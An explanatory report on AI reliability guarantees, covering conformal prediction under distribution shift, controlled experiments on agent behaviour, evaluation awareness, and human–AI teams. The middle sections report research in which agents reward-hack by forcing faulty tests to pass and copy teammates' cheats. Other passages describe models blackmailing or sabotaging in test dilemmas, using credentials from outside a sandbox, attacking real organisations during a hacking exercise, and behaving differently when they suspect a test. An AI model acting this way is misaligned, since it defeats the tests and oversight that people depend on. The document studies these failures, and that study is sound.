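A failure rate describes a system as a whole. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, attaches a guarantee to the system's answers by letting it give a set of answers to each question. Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions, and its developer wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. This percentage is the coverage, and the error target α is 10%.

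1. The developer takes 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, the developer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. The general rule for n cases is to take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and 0.9 × 100 is 90.
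4. For a new question, the system calculates the score that each option would have if it were the right answer, and returns every option whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives A 55%, B 25%, C 12% and D 8%, the set contains A and B.

The proof ranks the new question's score for its right answer together with the 99 calibration scores, from lowest to highest, with ties broken at random. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The rank is therefore 90 or lower with probability 90/100. In that case, at most 89 calibration scores are below the new score, so it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the right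 answer is in the set.

The argument requires no assumptions about the model, which can be a black box. If the model is poor, correct answers get high scores, so the threshold rises and the sets grow, possibly until they contain every option.

### An average, not a promise to each person

The 90% coverage is an average over all the cases the system will handle. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are adults, for whom coverage is 95%, and 10% are children, for whom it is 45%. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds. It would hold even if a group that makes up 10% of cases got a wrong set every time, as long as everybody else always got a right one.

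Developers can calibrate each group separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for language models that call software tools, with a separate threshold for each role that a piece of data plays in the call. Every group needs its own labelled cases. For a 10% target, a group with fewer than nine cases has no usable threshold, and the only valid set is the one containing every answer. Developers cannot calibrate for individuals this way, because no one has past cases exchangeable with one particular patient. Participants in *Science of Safe AI* raised a related worry about clinical systems, that each new patient might be out of distribution.

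The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases that the developer might have drawn. With sets of 99 cases, about 6% of draws produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 85%, and it stays there for as long as that threshold is in use. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies a related method to language-model reasoning, points out that a test can therefore show an error rate above the target without contradicting the theorem. Stricter methods add a margin so that the chosen threshold meets the target with a set probability, such as 90%.

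Many applications need one answer, not a set. The system can then answer when its confidence is high and abstain otherwise, with a limit on the error rate among the answers it gives. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows how much abstention this takes at the very least. Let μ be the model's error rate on all questions and α the limit. Abstaining on a share a of the questions removes at most a share a of errors, so μ − a can be no larger than α(1 − a), and

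a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

When at most 10% of answers were allowed to be wrong, a large model that was wrong 24% of the time when picking out names in text had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. On questions people had typed into a search engine, five smaller models were wrong 80% of the time on average, and the minimum was 78%. A better model can lower these minimums, but a better statistical method can't.

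### What a shift does to the guarantee

Now let the calibration cases come from one distribution, P, and the new cases from another, Q. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If it is 0.15, no event is more than 15 percentage points likelier under Q. One such event is that the set misses the right answer. Its probability was at most 10%, so it is now at most 25%:

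coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q) = 1 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.75

The guaranteed minimum coverage has fallen from 90% to 75%, though the true coverage may be higher. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves the same kind of bound for each role in a tool call.

The bound is often much looser than necessary when P and Q describe the raw data. If a new scanner prints a different logo in the corner of every image, the total variation distance between old and new images is 1, its highest possible value, even if the network ignores the logo. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that uses only the distributions of the scores, which may hardly differ. But the scores depend on the right answers, so measuring the distance between their distributions requires labels for the new cases.

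### What each repair assumes

Reweighting makes the calibration cases resemble the new ones. Suppose 20% of the calibration scans came from trauma patients, and 60% of the scans at a new hospital do. Each trauma scan gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each other scan gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In general, the weight of an input x is q(x)/p(x), its frequency in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration cases at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight, including the weight of the new case in the total.

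This weighting restores the full 90% if the relationship between inputs and right answers hasn't changed and the weights are accurate. It also reduces the effective sample size, so the 99 weighted cases in the example carry about as much information as 50 unweighted ones.

Accurate weights are hard to get for text. A developer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but two collections of prompts can differ in so many ways that the estimates become unreliable and extreme. The new prompt's own weight can then be so much larger than the weights of the calibration cases that the prediction set includes every possible answer. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) represent each prompt's meaning with 384 numbers, estimate the weights from those numbers and replace the new prompt's weight with a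 more stable value.

They tested 16 open models by calibrating on one exam subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction missed its 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. Their method raised the median coverage of every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger. However, its theorem guarantees only 90% minus a term for any difference in scores that the weights fail to remove.

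When conditions drift slowly, Barber and colleagues suggest giving recent cases more weight. This doesn't require knowing the shift in advance, but coverage can still fall short of its target by an amount that depends on how fast the data drift.

Distributionally robust methods give a guarantee for every distribution in a stated set, without estimating Q. If the set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 from that of the calibration data, the developer can aim for 5% errors instead of 10%, which with 99 cases means taking the 95th smallest score. Coverage then stays at 90% or more for every distribution in the set. For a distance of 0.15, the developer would have to aim for a negative error rate, so without further assumptions the only safe prediction set is the one that contains every possible answer.

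Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, measure the shift differently, by how far the old inputs have to move on average to turn into the new ones. This is the Wasserstein distance, ρ. Their bound is

average loss in the new setting ≤ average loss in the old setting + ρ · L

where the loss measures how bad an answer is, from 0 to 1, and L limits how fast it can change as the input changes. With ρ = 0.1 and L = 0.5, the average loss rises by at most 0.05. The techniques that neural network verifiers use can supply L, so this is one of the few places where proof and statistics fit together directly. The bound again assumes an unchanged pattern of right answers. As with the worst-case braking distance in a car's shield, someone also has to choose how bad a case to allow for. If the new distribution lies outside the set, the guarantee does not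 cover it.

Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, makes no assumption about how the data change but needs feedback. After each prediction the system receives the right answer and adjusts a working error target, α_t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working target by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working target holds steady only when about one set in ten misses.

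The working target can't run away. Below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the target rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and has to miss, so the target falls. Adding up all the steps then shows that the average error over T cases differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

whatever the data do. If the working target starts at 0.1, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. Gibbs and Candès tried the method on share prices. A fixed threshold failed to cover the swings of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, whereas the adaptive one stayed close to 90%.

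*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this long-run guarantee as weaker than the original because it holds only on average over the stream of data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that the long-run bound does not describe coverage at any one time step. After a sudden change, several patients in a row may get prediction sets that miss the correct diagnosis before the threshold adjusts. The adjustment comes even later if a diagnosis takes weeks to confirm.

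### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Each repair relies on labels from the new setting or on an assumption that replaces them. The standard bound on error under shift explains why. Ben-David and colleagues published it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It covers any yes-or-no classifier h from a given family, such as all networks of a certain shape, and compares its error in the old setting, S, with its error in the new one, T:

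error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between the two settings in how often a pair of classifiers from the family disagrees. The term λ is the lowest total of old error and new error that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

To see why the bound holds, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d(S, T) more often in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most error_S(h) + error_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound, since the errors of h* in the two settings sum to λ.

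A developer can measure error_S(h) on old labelled data. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d(S, T), because you can check whether two classifiers disagree without knowing the right answer. But λ includes the error of h* in the new setting, which depends on the right answers there.

Two new hospitals could have exactly the same mix of head scans but define a bleed differently. Suppose the first uses the old hospital's definition, while the second also counts old, healed bleeds. Any calculation based only on the unlabelled scans gives the same result for both hospitals, although the network makes more mistakes at the second. Gokavarapu and colleagues argue more generally that, without an assumption about how answers relate to inputs, a bound on the error under new conditions needs a term that cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

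The bound is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a certificate. With a few hundred labelled cases from the new setting, it is easier to measure the error there directly.

### Results for language models and agents

A guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how the models ran. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer, and quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's parameters less precisely. A company might change either setting after calibration without thinking of the result as a new system.

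They tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, with a coverage target of 90%. When calibration and use had the same settings, coverage was 90.2%. When calibration used different settings, coverage averaged 63.9% across 11 combinations, with a low of 50.8%.

Temperature alone can cause this. Halving it squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. A threshold that admitted every answer above 25% would now leave out the second one, although the model has no new information. The headline numbers come from an unfavourable case, with the lowest temperature and the coarsest quantization in use. For other models and datasets, the same kind of mismatch did little harm or made the sets too large. The matched test gave no way to predict which of these outcomes would occur.

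As a distributionally robust remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for every listed combination of settings and using the largest threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% for each of those combinations, but the sets get larger, and unlisted combinations have no guarantee.

Other experiments compare a fixed threshold with one that keeps adjusting. *Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, set its threshold on short conversations and applied it to long ones. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical exam questions, for instance by putting the easy ones first, and allowed a 20% error rate. Kotte tested gradual change within a dataset and a move to a new dataset.

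| Experiment | What the numbers count | Fixed threshold | Adjusting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green SARC*, short to long conversations | coverage (target 90%) | 98.8% | 90.0% |
| *Conformal Selective Acting*, reordered medical questions | runs that broke the error limit | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kotte, change over time | set-ups that broke the error limit | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Kotte, new dataset | transfers that broke the error limit | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

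In the first row, the shift made the fixed threshold too strict, so the system rejected work it could have accepted. The adaptive result of exactly 90.0% is unsurprising, because the update rule pushes the average towards the target on any sequence of cases.

The last row shows the limits of adaptation. On the new datasets the models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time, while the error limit was 10%. By Kotte's formula, any method would have to abstain on between a third and four-fifths of the questions to stay within that limit, and the few runs that did so abstained on almost everything. A stricter monitor, which abstains whenever it can't certify the error rate, stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers, but it needs to be given the right answer even to questions on which it abstained. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on the answers it gave cannot guarantee the limit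 under arbitrary shift, unless it never answers. This matters in practice because hospitals often follow up only the cases that software flags.

Counting how often a method exceeds its error limit also doesn't show by how much. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, one standard method exceeded the 5% limit in all ten runs on two orderings of mathematics problems, but its error rate was 5.4% on one ordering and 14.6% on the other.

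An error rate can stay within its limit after conditions change if it started far enough below that limit. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, applied thresholds for omitted information set on one dataset to another. The error rate stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds were strict enough to keep errors on the original data well below 15%. The formal guarantee did not cover any of these transfers, so the paper still recommends recalibration for each new setting.

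*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied filters for longer texts. These split a model's answer into separate claims, score each one against reference documents and delete those with low scores. The filters guarantee, say, a 90% chance that every remaining claim is true. An empty answer satisfies this guarantee, and when the required probability was high, the filters often deleted everything. The guarantee failed when the calibration data didn't match the questions being asked, or when the researchers added distracting claims.

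Labelling cases from the new setting remains the most dependable fix. With a 10% error target, 99 such cases are enough to calculate a valid threshold there without estimating the shift. A staged release of a medical AI, in which doctors check its first cases, is one way to collect these labels.

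## Controlled experiments on AI behaviour under changed conditions

Labelled cases from a new hospital show how much worse a network does there. But the hospital may differ from the old one in its scanners, its patients and its staff, and the overall error rate doesn't reveal which of these is to blame. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the system fixed, change one condition and compare the failure rates:

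effect of the change = failure rate with the change − failure rate without it

Experiments on AI systems can hold almost everything fixed except the condition being tested. Medical researchers have to compare different groups of patients, but AI researchers can run copies of the same model, with the same instructions and settings, under both conditions. A model's output is usually partly random, so the copies still give different answers and each condition needs many runs. Because the researchers also build the changed condition themselves, they know what the right behaviour would be and don't have to estimate how far the new data is from the old, as the statistical repairs do.

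*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested how accurate existing image classifiers would be when only the test photographs changed. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. For the 2019 paper, researchers collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs. The classifiers that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, so the old scores were still a good way to choose between classifiers, even though they were poor predictions of how often a classifier would be right on new photographs.

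### The test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. To play, a language model needs a program around it, often called a harness, that describes the state of the environment, passes on the model's moves and determines what it can remember. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

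The two harnesses may differ in several ways, so the scores show that the setup matters but not which part of it. Comparing scores from different harnesses also makes it easy to rank models wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Astra is 21 points ahead of it if you compare each model's best published score, but almost 9 points behind with the same harness.

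A company that guarantees a model's usefulness should report the model's score in the setup its customers will use. Guaranteeing that a model cannot do something dangerous is harder, because a low score in one setup doesn't rule out a high score in another. Doula and Mühlhäuser varied only temperature and quantization and found that these smaller changes can matter too.

### When the test itself is faulty

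SWE-bench Verified was once the standard test of AI programming. In each task, a model must fix a real software fault, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

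Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so a believable total can hide large errors. Suppose a model can solve 70% of problems it has never seen, has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, and loses a tenth of its correct solutions to faulty tests. Its score is

(0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%) × 0.9 ≈ 68%

which is close to its real ability by accident. If its successor is no better at programming but has memorised three-fifths of the answers, the same sum gives 79%. Buyers would see an improvement of 11 points that they would never notice in their own work.

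When a test rejects correct solutions, a model that passes it has probably seen the expected answer or found a way round the test. Researchers can therefore measure dishonesty by adding a test that a program can pass only by cheating.

### Working alongside other agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School (Vaid, 2026), is the largest recent study of this kind. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The honest options were to submit a correct program that failed or to report the faulty test. Vaid counted forcing a pass as cheating, or reward hacking. The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents,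 most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and analysis of each experiment before running it.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, a file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

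In the first round, while the record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents cheated. A further experiment traced these first cheats to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to the team itself. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

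The effect of an accepted cheat varied between models. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

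An accepted cheat could influence other agents both by showing them a method that works and by suggesting, through its label, that the method is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The label matters, but most agents still copied code that they had reason to think was forbidden. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 still cheated.

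The influence of seeing an accepted cheat lasted as long as the conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the rest 2%. This comparison is weaker than the others, because Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater but not which agents cheated afterwards. A problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its neighbours to cheat too. Some agents may also have given up on honest solutions after watching them fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail,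 compared with none of those shown an empty record. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

A guarantee about a single agent says little about a team of them. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69%. If the cheat is then accepted and everyone sees it, the expected rate in the second round is about

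0.69 × 94% + 0.31 × 4% ≈ 66%

A developer could correctly measure a 7% cheating rate for a single agent, and the team would still cheat on two-thirds of its tasks. Cutting the individual rate to 1% would lower the team's rate to about 17%. The calculation is greatly simplified, but it shows why nobody can work out a team's failure rate by multiplying up a single agent's. The operating conditions for a guarantee about an agent have to include what its teammates may show it. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would address the problem at its source.

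The numbers may not carry over to other workplaces, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Planting can also lead a study to underestimate the effect if all the cheats are handmade. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

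### Distance from training

Those experiments changed the surroundings of a finished model. Researchers can instead vary the training and keep the tests fixed to find out how far alignment training generalizes. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, but it can include only a small sample of the situations the model will meet.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of example conversations, measuring the size of each set in tokens (word fragments).

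| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| An AI declines similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly bad. All of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test, yet the model still gave in two-thirds as often as before. Examples that included the reasons for resisting worked far better. The advice conversations matched the best result with a 28th of the data. They were also the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. Their quality mattered a lot, since misbehaviour rose to 19% without the step in which Claude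 rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

Training close to the test lowered the score on the dilemmas but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour and are not shown in the table. The model trained on advice did better on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that direct training removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

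Seven months later, the head of another team at the same company was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The first thing Kutasov and colleagues tried also generalized poorly, and they found the advice conversations only after working through many variants. They chose the best set partly by its score on the dilemmas, so that score probably overstates its performance somewhat, and the audits are better evidence. Their experiments also used older models, while Lindsey was writing about the company's experience up to December 2026. On this evidence, alignment training can generalize well, but developers shouldn't assume that it will.

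AI may make it easier to find better training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them). The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the approach needs a benchmark for each failure, so it can't help with failures that nobody has noticed. Anthropic adds that the audits are only a stand-in for real-world misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not check whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks.

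### Awareness of being tested

If a model can tell that it is in an experiment, the experiment cannot hold everything fixed. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has become common.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, was tested on whether it would stay inside a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that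 tests advanced models, separately tested a pre-release version. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Let w be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u its rate when it suspects nothing. The test measures

w·a + (1 − w)·u

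but a user who never arouses the model's suspicion gets u. Suppose the 96% also applied to the sandbox test, with its 3.1% rate of misbehaviour. If suspicion makes no difference, then u is 3.1% as well. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4% of runs, and u is 0.031/0.04, or 78%. Both are extreme cases, and the truth is probably much nearer the first, but the test result fits either. More runs of the same test would not help, because they would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

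In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's published results barely address how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internal state linked this suspicion to a concrete choice, but Anthropic did not estimate the direction or size of the change. A model that notices a test causes no problem for testers if it behaves as it would anyway, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution.

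In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative, and chose the wording that seemed most likely to have an effect. The line might also work as a reminder to behave well, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A control line that asked for good behaviour without mentioning a test would help to separate these explanations.

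A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The paper therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour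 as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because better training and better recognition of tests would both produce the same improvement. UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in these tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The sandbox figures are ambiguous for the same reason, since Mythos 5.2 improved on Mythos 5 by 36 points but is also quicker to suspect a test.

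Testers may soon find it harder to tell when a model is suspicious. They mostly learn this from its written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

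### How far the results reach

Experiments are most conclusive when they reveal a failure. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task in nine of 43 runs, which is enough to refute the claim that it stays within them, however unusual the exercise was. Experiments are also good for identifying causes. If two groups of agents see the same code under different labels and behave differently, the label caused the difference, at least in that setting.

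Finding no cheating supports a much narrower conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If those cases were independent, its true cheating rate in such cases is below about 3.5%, with 95% confidence. Vaid usually ran six agents on each of 14 problems, and if agents on the same problem always behave alike, the limit rises to 19%. Both limits apply only to tasks like these. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Vaid found the opposite order between the two companies' models.

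Testing one change at a time can also miss how two changes interact. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, only 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, but 82% did when the cheat was labelled as accepted. A developer who tested the warning only on an unlabelled record would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

Researchers can't test every combination of conditions. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, can occur in 1,048,576 combinations, and testing 84 agents in each would take 88 million runs, over 4,000 times as many as in all of Vaid's experiments. Even then, the tests would cover only the conditions that somebody had thought of.

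## Experiments on explanations, human–AI teams and model internals

Tests cover only the conditions that somebody has thought of, so developers often rely on people to catch the remaining failures. A radiologist can overrule a network that misses a bleed, and an inspector can examine a model before its release. Interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, could help both. The radiologist has to decide whether to trust the answer for one patient, while the inspector wants evidence of why the model behaves as it does, ideally strong enough to support a guarantee about untested cases.

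### When a team beats both of its members

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A human–AI team achieves complementarity if it does better than either the person or the AI alone.

Suppose a doctor and a model each read the same 100 head scans and each gets 85 right, but they mostly make mistakes on different scans.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
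|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 13 |
| Doctor wrong | 13 | 2 |

If the doctor always follows the model, or always ignores it, the team gets 85 scans right. With perfectly appropriate reliance it would get 98, because only two scans defeat both of them. Assume that the doctor keeps any answer the model agrees with, so that only the 26 disagreements matter. Let a be the share of the model's correct objections that the doctor accepts, and b the share of its wrong objections that the doctor accepts. The team then gets

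72 + 13a + 13(1 − b) = 85 + 13(a − b)

scans right. With a at 60% and b at 20%, that is 90.2. Now suppose that an explanation makes the model more persuasive, so that a rises to 80% and b to 40%. The doctor accepts more good advice and more bad advice, and the team still gets 90.2. An explanation improves this team's accuracy only if it widens the gap between a and b.

Complementarity is harder to reach when one partner is much better. Suppose the model gets 95 scans right and the doctor 80, with 78 that both get right, 17 that only the model gets right and two that only the doctor does. The team's score is then 80 + 17a − 2b, where a is the share of the model's correct objections that the doctor accepts and b is the share of its wrong ones. Even a doctor who never accepts a wrong objection has to accept more than 88% of the correct ones for the team to beat the model. If the doctor accepts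 80% of the correct objections and half of the wrong ones, the team gets 92.6, which is much better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone.

### What explanations do to reliance

Many studies had found that human–AI teams became more accurate when people saw an explanation with each recommendation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one study, people distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

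Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews, and a bonus for scoring above 90% gave participants a reason not to copy it.

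Even without explanations, the teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Adding explanations did not significantly change the teams' accuracy. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but for beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong, which means that a and b in the example both rose.

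Handwritten explanations of the reviews did no better than automatic ones, so the quality of the explanations doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Yet on beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the handwritten explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. High user ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation works.

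Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned early to distrust the AI. Explanations may help where people can recognise a bad one, but people are less likely to do so when the AI is judging a faint bleed than when it is judging an angry book review.

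### What hundreds of experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured each difference by Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower.

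| Comparison | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team and people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … on decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … on creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
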